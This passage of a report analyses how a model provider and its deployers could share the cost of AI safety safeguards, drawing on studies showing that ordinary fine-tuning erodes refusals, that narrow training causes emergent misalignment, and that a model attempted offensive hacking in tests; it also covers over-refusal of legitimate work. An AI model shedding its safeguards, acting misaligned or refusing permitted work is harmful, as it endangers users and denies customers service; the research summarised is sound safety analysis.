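In the running example, each of the three deployers would secure itself even if acting alone, so they join in the first round and pay 35 each. The provider would not secure itself alone, but once the deployers have joined, its safeguard, which costs 60, makes three filters costing 75 in total unnecessary, so it joins in the second round. Its share is 60 − 75 = −15, so it receives 15 more than the safeguard costs.

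| | Acting separately | Shapley value | Agreeable allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 30 | 13.75 | −15 |
| Each deployer | 35 | 25.42 | 35 |
| All four firms | 135 | 90 | 90 |

The firms together still save 45, but the provider keeps all of it. Each deployer pays the provider 25 for a safeguard that replaces a filter costing 25, so signing leaves the deployer no better or worse off. With ten deployers, the provider would collect 250 for a safeguard that costs 60.

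The agreeable allocation, when it exists, is quick to compute, treats interchangeable firms alike and lies in the core under private information. Under public information, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan can guarantee only that no firm pays more than it would if all firms acted separately. Their public-information version gives the same shares in the running example, so a deployer could still cut its cost from 35 to 10 by leaving while the other two paid.

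The shares can also jump when a penalty changes slightly. If the provider's penalty were 60, it would join in the first round with the deployers. The agreeable allocation would then equal the Shapley value, and every firm would pay 22.50. At a penalty of 59, the provider receives 15. A provider with a penalty of 60 could therefore gain 37.50 by convincing the others that its penalty was 59.

Deployers have a similar incentive to appear careless. Suppose one deployer's penalty were 30 instead of 50, so that on its own it would accept the penalty rather than buy a filter. It would join in the third round, after the provider, and pay only the 10 for its own precautions. The other two would still pay 35. The firms that would have protected themselves would thus pay for a safeguard that this deployer gets free.

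If all three deployers had a penalty of 30, nobody would join in the first round and the allocation would not exist, even though the firms could cut their joint cost from 120 to 90. This failure would be especially bad because without a scheme no deployer would guard against the fault. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan define wider versions of the allocation that let firms further apart in the network deal with each other. One of these always exists, but it takes longer to compute, and in some networks it is the same as the Shapley value.

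The restriction to direct partners may matter less for AI than for food or machinery. A provider already has contracts with most of its paying customers, so it can collect from them, though customers that buy through a reseller would be harder to include. Deployers mainly lack a way to check how their shares are calculated without seeing each other's costs. An independent administrator could keep those costs confidential and calculate the Shapley shares, which would leave the deployers with part of the saving.

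### Trials on food-industry networks

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan tested how often the agreeable allocation exists in networks of real companies. They started with 2,339 alliances formed in food manufacturing between 2006 and 2020, such as one between a maker of weight-management supplements and a company that puts them in its muesli. From these they took the 50 connected networks with at least five firms. The largest contains 1,092 firms, and the other 49 average about seven.

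The tests use real networks with simulated costs. In each of 1,000 runs per network, every firm received a random cost of between 15 and 25 for removing its own risk and between 3 and 5 for guarding each link. Each firm's penalty was between 17 and 23, plus one for each partner.

The agreeable allocation existed in 56.7% of the runs. It existed most often, in 74.3% of runs, in a star-shaped network, where one central firm deals with all the others. It existed least often, in 2.6% and 4% of runs, in two networks where all six firms dealt with each other. In only 0.79% of the runs, the Shapley value took the simple form that direct partners can carry out between themselves.

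A firm with five unsecured partners has to guard five links, so if it acts alone it will often prefer to bear the penalty. If every firm is in that position, none joins in the first round. For firms with identical costs, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that the allocation exists if the network has no sufficiently dense cluster. It does not exist if a cluster's members have many links to each other and few to anyone else.

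The published percentages do not quite fit the published cost ranges. In the six-firm networks, a firm acting alone would have to spend at least 30 to avoid a penalty of at most 28, so the first round should always be empty and the allocation should almost never exist. The simulation probably differed in some detail from its description. The ranking of the networks matches the theory and seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

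A second trial more closely resembled an AI chain: firms that sell to consumers had the largest penalty, and it halved with each step back from the consumer. The agreeable allocation existed in 71.35% of these runs, while direct partners could carry out the Shapley value in only 34.47%. In 15 of the 50 networks, they could never do so. When the penalties for all the firms in a network were drawn from the same range, the two rules nearly always gave the same shares.

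An AI provider surrounded by customers resembles the star network, with the further advantage that risk runs mainly outwards from the centre. A deployer with one provider has only one such link to guard, so it is more likely to act alone to protect itself, and therefore to join in the first round. Deployers that depend on several providers have more links to guard. But an allocation can exist without making any deployer better off, as in the running example, where it leaves every deployer exactly where it started.

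### Paid access and open weights

A deployer that leaves pays only 10 because it keeps the benefit of the safeguard. Whether it can keep that benefit depends on how it gets the model. With paid access, the model usually stays on the provider's machines. In the arrangement that Qian and colleagues describe, even a version fine-tuned for one deployer stays there, and the deployer's product sends the provider a request every time a consumer uses the product. The provider can therefore charge for every use. It could also give the safer model only to contributors and keep other deployers on the old one. A deployer that refused to pay would then have to buy its own filter, and its cost would go back to 35.

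With open weights, a deployer can download the model and run it elsewhere. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Alibaba can charge deployers that run Qwen on its cloud, but not those that run it on their own machines. Once Alibaba publishes a safer version, anyone can copy it, whether or not they helped pay for it, so here a deployer that stays out does pay 10.

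A provider can also change its policy on releasing model weights. Xu and colleagues point out that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but in 2026 released Muse Spark only through its own apps and an interface for developers. OpenAI added open-weight models to a range that had consisted mostly of closed ones. A scheme's designer should ask what happens to the contributions if the provider makes either change.

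Even when non-payers can be excluded, parties can still be tempted to hold out. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each family gains 8. If one family instead refuses to take part, it can expect to buy access later for half of what that access is worth to it. Counting that payment, the other family would gain 4 from buying the good cable and 5 from buying the poor one, so it buys the poor one, and the family that held out gains 10. Both families therefore have a reason to hold out, and at best they end up with the poor cable.

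The same can happen with a safer model. Suppose a deployer that stays out of the scheme can later buy access to the safeguarded model for a third of the 25 it saves by using it. It then pays 18.33 in total, including its own precautions, compared with 25.42 for joining at the start. If all three deployers wait, the provider can expect only 25 from them, less than the 30 it is short, so it does not install the safeguard. If latecomers gave up half of their saving, the provider could expect 37.50 and would install the safeguard without any scheme. The need for a scheme therefore depends a good deal on how well the provider bargains.

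Ellingsen and Paltseva find, more generally, that when outsiders have more bargaining power, membership and investment tend to be lower. The provider could try to prevent this by announcing that latecomers will never get the safer model. But few deployers would believe it, because once the safeguard exists, the provider gains by selling it to anyone who will pay. Leaving some customers on the faulty model could also expose the provider to part of its own penalty.

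Some deployers can threaten more credibly than others to switch to an open model. In Xu and colleagues' model, a deployer learns to adapt the AI model it uses, and much of this knowledge may be useless with a different one. An app developer with two years of experience with one provider's model would probably tolerate a higher safety charge than a new customer, so the scheme is more likely to lose newcomers.

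### Making refusal less attractive

The table shows how the terms affect a deployer's choice in the running example, assuming that the other two deployers are willing to pay.

| Terms | Cost if it contributes | Cost if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no conditions | 25.42 | 10 |
| Paid access, late entry for a third of the saving | 25.42 | 18.33 |
| Open weights, no safeguard unless all three sign | 25.42 | 35 |
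| Paid access, old model for non-payers | 25.42 | 35 |

Under a minimum-participation clause, as in the third row, the agreement takes effect only if enough firms sign. If all three deployers must sign, each knows that its refusal would stop the safeguard, so it signs. The clause has to be binding, though. If one deployer refuses, the other two would still save 6.67 each by going ahead without it, and a deployer that expects this will refuse. The firms could agree in advance to refund all contributions if too few sign, and not to start a smaller scheme for a year.

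McEvoy's experiments suggest how people respond to such a clause. Students in groups of ten decided whether to join a coalition or opt out, and could see one another's decisions in real time. If fewer than a target number joined, nobody paid. The target was always the smallest number that made contributing worthwhile. When it was three, enough people joined in 96% of trials. When contributing cost more and the target was six, enough joined in only 62%, and most of the first decisions were refusals. A target that requires most deployers to join may therefore fail even when all of them would benefit.

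Those students had to accept the target they were given. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), the players voted on the target. The theory predicted that they would choose an efficient number of members and reach it, and the experiments found the method highly effective. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) also model the minimum as something the countries choose, to explain why countries that expect to be tempted to free-ride agree to bind themselves. Both papers suggest that deployers should help to set the target. But deployers can switch to another provider, an option with no equivalent for countries that reject a climate treaty.

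Requiring every deployer to sign is impractical when a provider has thousands of customers. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once enough countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for at least 55% of emissions in 1990. A safeguard agreement could similarly require signatures from customers that account for, say, 80% of the provider's revenue. Small deployers would know that their signatures hardly mattered, and many would stay out. If a few customers provide most of the revenue, the contributions lost from these small deployers may be too small to worry about.

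Another possibility is to start with the largest customers. Suppose one of the three deployers is a bank whose filter would cost 45 instead of 25, and which has enough at stake to buy it. The bank could pay the provider the missing 30 and still save 15. But if it announces that it will pay, the other two have no reason to contribute, so its example would not tip them into contributing the way one airline's could tip others in the baggage game.

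The bank would do better to offer to pay 20 on the condition that each of the other two pays 5. They would accept if the alternative was spending 25 on their own filters, but not if they expected the bank to pay the full 30 when they refused. So the bank, too, has to commit itself, by ruling out paying the full 30 alone. A small deployer can weaken the bank's position by publicly ruling out payment before the bank makes its offer. Large customers still help a scheme because they can afford to negotiate and their money makes the target easier to reach, but their example alone is unlikely to persuade the others to join.

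If access is paid, the provider can add a safety charge to every deployer's fee, so it doesn't have to rely on deployers choosing to join. In the running example, any charge between 10 and 25 per deployer would work. At 10, the three deployers together just cover the provider's shortfall, and at 25 each pays as much as its own filter would have cost. Ordinary bargained fees already return some of a provider's safety spending, but Tsoy finds that they don't return all of it. The extra charge therefore helps only if the provider commits to the additional spending before it collects the money. Otherwise it can keep the charge and spend no more on safety than it would have anyway.

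The deployers should also fix the rest of the fee when they agree to the charge. Xu and colleagues find that when a government subsidises the use of a model, the developer sometimes raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more overall. A provider whose safeguard saves its customers money could likewise try to raise its fee by more than they save.

A compulsory charge will also fall on some deployers that gain little from the safeguard. A deployer whose filter costs only 5 pays a total of 15 without the scheme, and a charge of 15.42 would raise that to 25.42. It would be better off outside the scheme, so this division of the bill is not in the core. Dixit and Olson accept a degree of compulsion as a way to restore efficiency, but a deployer that can switch providers doesn't have to accept it. The provider could let such customers keep the old model at the old price, with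 their own filters. Maintaining two versions would cost the provider less than losing these customers only if there were enough of them.

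## Measuring whether a safeguard survives adaptation and what it costs in usefulness

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan assume that a supplier passes on no risk once it has removed its own. But a deployer that fine-tunes an AI model may undo part of the provider's safety work without noticing. Tsoy's model also omits this effect, because it includes the safety data that a deployer adds but not the ordinary training that could weaken the provider's safeguards.

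Many firms and hobbyists adapt models this way. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found 2,688 public derivatives of a few small models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

If a safeguard only partly survives adaptation, the deployer has to keep some of its own protection. The retention rate is the fraction of a deployer's spending on protection against model failures that the safeguard makes unnecessary after adaptation. The running example has so far used a rate of 1, so each deployer could drop its filter and save the full 25.

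### What further training does to refusals

The early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 requests that it should have refused, and GPT-4 graded the answers. After one pass through one of these collections, Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2.

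Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran similar tests on newer models with seven or eight billion weights. Training on just 100 harmless examples raised Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. But the conditions were harsh. The training adjusted every weight in the model and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 69% to 55%, so a deployer would probably have noticed a problem. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the share of unsafe answers was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

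They also tested whether more safety training at the start would help, which is close to what a scheme's contributors would be paying for. It usually left the adapted model safer, but still far from safe. Training on about 10,000 additional refusals reduced the original model's unsafe answers to zero. After further training on the same 100 harmless examples, 59.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 75.4% without the additional refusals. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the share was 31.2% instead of 44.8%. With LoRA and only 100 examples, the additional refusals raised the share from 2.4% to 11%.

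How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the subject of the data. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured how often they refused harmful requests. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, the model refused less often after fine-tuning. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before.

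| Training data | Models tested | Fall in refusal rate (percentage points) | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to 5.6 | 93% to 100% |
| Medical | 2 | 15.7 to 23.8 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal | 2 | 28.4 to 35.9 | 54% to 65% |
| General instructions | 4 | 26.4 to 44.2 | 43% to 62% |
| Code | 4 | 0.3 to 64.5 | 17% to nearly 100% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The choice of test can also greatly change the measured refusal rate. After medical training, the same version of Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another.

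### From refusals to the deployer's own losses

For the medical app, the results depend on who did the fine-tuning. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, compared with 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical version. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from. The two studies may have used different versions, but an app developer should not choose a fine-tuner based on one published score.

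There is little evidence that larger models avoid losing safety when adapted. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. An invented dose is a different kind of failure, because the doctor's request was reasonable. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is closer to the app developer's problem because it includes tests of how models handle contradictions that matter for patient safety. A medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3 did worse than the original on every safety measure in the study. This result covers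 only one model, but it suggests that fine-tuning can weaken ordinary reliability as well as refusals.

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to open-ended questions about power or society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in several model families with bad medical or financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. A correction applied at runtime reduced the rate to between 20% and 25%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff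 and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but varies a lot between questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

A financial firm might train a model on years of old customer conversations without checking how good the advice in them was, even though no sensible deployer would deliberately train one on bad advice.

### Repairing the damage

Refusals lost in fine-tuning can be restored with few safety examples. Guo and colleagues found that ten brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The fine-tuned model still contained the signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. When they replaced the final layer's activity with that of the original model, about 97% of the original preference for refusing returned.

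Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing safety examples into the harmless training data lowered the share of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 500. The two studies used different models and tests, and Guo and colleagues added their safety examples only after adaptation had weakened the model's safeguards.

A deployer can also try to prevent the damage. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how likely they are to weaken refusals. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples were safer than before training. *SafeGene* (2026) instead adds a reusable component to a model after fine-tuning. Across five families of models, harmful requests succeeded 32.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% with the component added, while accuracy on the deployer's task stayed the same. On these figures,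 fine-tuning did fairly modest damage, and most of the vulnerability existed beforehand.

One repair method that Seth and colleagues tested left a model unable to solve any of the problems in a standard mathematics test. Methods that retrain the model with extra safety constraints restored refusals well in several cases, but they need the original fine-tuning data, which an app developer that buys its model from a fine-tuner may not have.

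The provider can make its safeguard more durable, too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals survived later fine-tuning better when the provider's safety-training data was unlike the fine-tuning data. Harmfulness differed by up to 10.33%, and the benefit added to that of the deployer's own defences. However, a provider would need to know roughly what its deployers plan to train on to use this finding.

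Cheap repairs could help or hurt a cost-sharing scheme. If they depend on the provider's earlier training, they raise the retention rate at little cost. But if a few examples would protect a deployer equally well without the provider's safeguard, the deployer no longer needs a filter that costs 25. In the running example, the provider's safeguard stops being worthwhile once each deployer can protect itself for less than 10.

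### Which safeguards travel best

A provider can filter its training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents connected with dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards applied after the initial training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

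The main weakness of the filtered models is that they can still use the missing information if they get it from outside, for example through a search tool. So a deployer can weaken this safeguard without any training, by connecting the model to other software.

Filtering is also harder when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The previous model, K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The filtering therefore offset only a small part of the increase in hacking ability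 between the two models. These scores are for the model as released, so it is unclear how much of the reduction would survive fine-tuning.

Filters of this kind mainly protect the public from people who misuse the model. A travel agency gains little from them, so their cost mostly belongs outside the cost game, like the cost of OpenAI's isolated research environments. Filtering the training data also can't stop a model from inventing doses, because this comes from the model's tendency to make things up rather than from a subject that a provider could remove from the data.

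Other safeguards run outside the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can defeat protections inside a model, while controls run separately by the platform can persist. For example, a filter on the provider's servers checks requests and answers however the deployer has trained the model. Such controls matter when a model's own safeguards fail. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during government tests. The closed American models in the comparison have additional safeguards around them, but TechInformed notes that these were switched off for the evaluation.

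A filter on the provider's servers protects a deployer only while the model runs there. It also has little information about the deployer's business. It might block instructions for making a poison, but it can't detect when a clinic's notes give a different dose from the one the doctor said.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | With open weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Lasted well in tests on biology | Stays in the model | Outside information can replace what the filter removed |
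| Safety training | Varies from almost intact to mostly lost | Stays in the model, but may weaken | Depends on how each deployer adapts the model |
| Filter on the provider's servers | Persists | Does not travel | Knows little about the deployer's business |

The server filter is also the easiest safeguard to withhold from a deployer that won't pay, but much of its cost grows with use, which leaves less to share. Safety training is better suited to a cost-sharing scheme, but its durability is the least predictable.

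### Adding the retention rate to the example

The calculation below extends the published model, which has no retention rate, and its numbers are illustrative. If the retention rate is *r*, the safeguard saves each deployer 25*r* on its filter. As before, it costs the provider 60 and spares it a penalty of 30. With three deployers, the total saving is

3 × 25*r* − (60 − 30) = 75*r* − 30

This is positive only if *r* is above 0.4. The Shapley value divides the saving as follows:

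| Retention rate | Saving on each filter | Total saving | Each deployer's gain | Provider's gain | Deployers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 45 | 9.58 | 16.25 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 30 | 6.67 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No saving |

At a rate of 0.5, two deployers together save only 25, which doesn't cover the provider's shortfall of 30. All three deployers are therefore needed, and the four firms split the net saving equally. Each deployer pays the provider 10.63, about two-thirds of what it pays at a rate of 1, although it gets only half the benefit.

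With a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, a deployer can no longer free-ride on the other two, even if it can see what they are doing. If it leaves, the safeguard doesn't go ahead and it pays 35 again. But the reward for cooperating is small, and at 0.5, legal and administrative costs of 2 per firm would cancel it.

Deployers will often have different rates. Suppose the medical fine-tuner has a rate of 0.2, while the other two use the model unchanged and have a rate of 1. The total saving is 25. The fine-tuner pays the provider 3.75 and each of the others pays 17.08, slightly more than the 15.42 they would pay if the safeguard worked fully for everyone. This seems fair, because the fine-tuner gets much less from the safeguard. But the fine-tuner also has a reason to understate how much of the safeguard survived, since claiming a rate of 0.2 when its true rate was 1 would save it 11.67. It would have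 no reason to damage the safeguard, because it gains 9.58 from the scheme at a rate of 1 and only 1.25 at 0.2.

Real retention rates are difficult to estimate. In the experiments by Seth and colleagues, more than 40% of refusals survived in 15 of the 16 cases, and more than 60% in 11. If spending on protection fell in proportion to refusals restored, most of those cases would exceed the break-even point. But a deployer usually can't buy part of a filter. If the adapted model is still too risky to run without one, a flat-priced filter costs the same as before, so the retention rate is zero.

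A deployer can adjust its spending on protection more easily when part of it goes to staff. Suppose a deployer spends 5 on a filter licence and 20 on people who check the answers the filter blocks. If the provider's safeguard halves the number of blocked answers, the staff cost falls to 10 but the licence still costs 5, so the deployer saves 10 out of 25, a rate of 0.4. A designer should therefore ask deployers which costs they would cut, and should not treat a refusal score as the retention rate.

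### When the safeguard refuses legitimate work

A safeguard can fully survive fine-tuning and still leave a deployer worse off if the model refuses legitimate requests from the deployer's customers. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models would not analyse the attack on its systems. Li and colleagues also found that external filters prevented some dangerous medical answers but often blocked clumsily, without offering the safe advice that, for example, a parent whose child has swallowed something would need.

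Some safety scores don't show when a safeguard makes a model less useful, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Seth and colleagues therefore score refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions separately. A deployer can sometimes fine-tune a model to refuse less, but risks losing refusals it wanted to keep.

Another illustrative extension shows how over-refusal affects the shares. Suppose the retention rate is again 1 and one of the three deployers runs an advice line for poisonings. The safeguard saves the advice line 25 on its filter but costs it 40 in lost work, so it is 15 worse off. The four firms together still save 5, because they pay 130 with the safeguard and 135 without it.

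The Shapley value gives the advice line a contribution of −11.25, so the scheme pays it, but it is still 3.75 worse off than before. The other three firms have an even stronger objection, because they would pay only 80 if they formed their own group and ignored the advice line's losses. The advice line will accept a total cost of no more than 35, and the others no more than 80. These limits add up to 115, which is less than 130, so the core is empty. The published model's guarantee of a stable division fails here because the model doesn't cover safeguards that harm somebody.

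The designer could solve this by requiring the group to compensate any deployer that its safeguard harms, whether or not that deployer joins. The advice line's fair share is then −15, which leaves it as well off as it was before the safeguard. The other three firms split the remaining saving of 5 equally, gaining 1.67 each, and the two ordinary deployers each pay the provider 23.33.

It may be cheaper to leave the advice line on the old model with its own filter. The four firms would then pay 80 + 35 = 115, plus the cost of keeping the old version running, so this is the better choice if that cost is less than 15.

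A deployer that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and without some check, almost every deployer could claim to be a special case. An independent reviewer could examine a sample of the refused requests and estimate how many were legitimate and what they were worth.

### Testing the adapted system before paying

Seth and colleagues point out that the firm that fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure the loss of safety, because the loss is in its own version of the model. A deployer should start by building its product twice, once on the provider's current model and once on the safeguarded model, with the same training data, instructions and connected tools. The difference between the two versions is what the safeguard adds for that deployer. Testing only the safeguarded model before and after fine-tuning would show how much safety it lost, but not whether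 the current model would have ended up less safe.

The test should focus on failures that cost the deployer money. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but its refusal rate for requests for unfair lending decisions fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A lender that relied on the general test would have missed a serious legal risk. The original model already handled lending requests badly, so the lender would have had little to gain from preserving its behaviour.

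The test should include some questions outside the deployer's subject, in case narrow training has caused wider problems. It should also include ordinary customer requests, to measure how much legitimate work each version refuses.

One run of the test is not enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from Canada's National Research Council, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests under various settings. Each run also needs many test cases. A product that passes 300 cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. A deployer would need about 2,300 cases for each version to have a good chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

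The deployer can then repeat the tests with its own filter switched off, and with staff checking fewer answers. The retention rate is the share of its current spending that it could cut while keeping failures at an acceptable level. Any major change to the model or training data calls for a new test.

At a retention rate of 0.5, a test that cost each deployer more than 1.875 would use up the deployer's gain. Deployers with similar products could share a test, but the results would be less reliable for any firm that trains its model differently.

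Timing is also a problem, because a scheme works best if deployers commit before the provider invests, but they can't test a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The provider could first try the safeguard on a smaller model and let deployers fine-tune that. The result would be only a rough guide, because the larger model in *JMedEthicBench* lost more of its safety than the smaller one.

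## Allowing for shared failures, hidden inheritance and attackers who adapt

In the running example, a deployer's expected penalty of 50 could come from a 2% chance each year of losing 2,500. The cost game uses only the expected penalty, so each deployer's share is the same whether the three fail in different years or all at once.

### When deployers fail together

Deployers of one model can fail together because they inherit the same fault. Suppose each of three deployers has a 2% chance of failing in a given year:

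| | Separate, independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three fail | 0.000008 | 0.02 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 0.059 | 0.02 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Expected loss | 150 | 150 |

Firms that care only about their average losses don't need to correct for shared failures, but anyone who has to keep money ready for a bad year does. With 100 such deployers, the average loss is 5,000 a year. If they fail independently, a fund of 15,000 covers six failures, which is enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If instead a single fault makes them all fail together, about once in 50 years, the fund must hold 250,000 to meet the same standard.

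The designer can correct for this by adding the cost of holding reserves to the expected penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that each deployer has a 2% chance of losing 1,500, an expected penalty of 30. Protecting itself costs 35, so it accepts the risk, and the provider's safeguard would save the four firms 30 in total. An insurer with many independent customers could cover the risk for little more than 30. If the customers fail together, the insurer must hold nearly 1,500 in reserve for each of them. If its investors want an extra 2% a year for that, the premium rises to about 60. Each deployer would then choose to protect itself for 35, and the joint saving from the safeguard would rise from 30 to 45. The correction changes nothing in the base example, because deployers with a penalty of 50 already buy filters.

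For a small firm, the correction may instead lower the expected penalty. A start-up worth 1,000 can't lose more than that, and its customers or creditors bear the rest, so it may treat a 2% chance of losing 2,500 as an expected penalty of 20 rather than 50.

### Whether a second provider helps

Buying from several providers may not protect a deployer from shared failures. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that gives two reasons. Separate products may depend on the same underlying model or cloud service, which the study calls concentration risk. Even products with nothing in common may make similar mistakes, which it calls correlation risk. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often either kind of failure happens.

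*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are by comparing hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger dataset, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that trend has continued, a deployer that buys the two best models on the market gets less variety in their mistakes than one that buys two mediocre models.

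These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't go directly into the table above. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so careful people would probably also make the same mistake more often than chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a later study of forecasts, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events. But when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so the high correlations reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as any flaws the models share. Some answers had probably also leaked into the training data.

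Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants are less suitable, but firms using different models still rejected many of the same people.

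Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A deployer that builds its filter on a second provider's model may likewise miss errors that both models make. It would then pay 25 for less protection than the cost game assumes, which makes a fix at the source more valuable. The deployer can check for this by testing the filter on mistakes its product has made, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

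Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often deployers would fail together. The designer can calculate the reserves twice, once assuming independent failures and once assuming fully shared ones, and see whether the assumption changes which firms would join.

### How insurers have responded

Insurers have mostly responded by limiting their exposure. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

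Three standard exclusions prompted many of these filings. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover injury, property damage or certain other harms arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A patient's injury from an invented dose could fall under this exclusion. But insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has secured the option but told regulators it has no current plans to apply it. The head of the broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

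Some insurers, by contrast, are adding AI cover. CFC added it explicitly to seven of its product lines in June 2026, but Allen finds that the new specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than the contracts themselves. Insurers say that several of these products cover a model that makes things up, but none covers the losses that build up across many customers when one provider's model fails.

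Leung and colleagues consider AI's made-up answers insurable, but the Geneva Association, an insurance research body that Allen cites, finds that generative AI fails to meet basic conditions for insurance, including a limit on the largest possible loss. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because Leung and colleagues assess one company's errors at a time. They treat the failure of a shared model as a separate risk, and they too find that ordinary insurance can't handle it.

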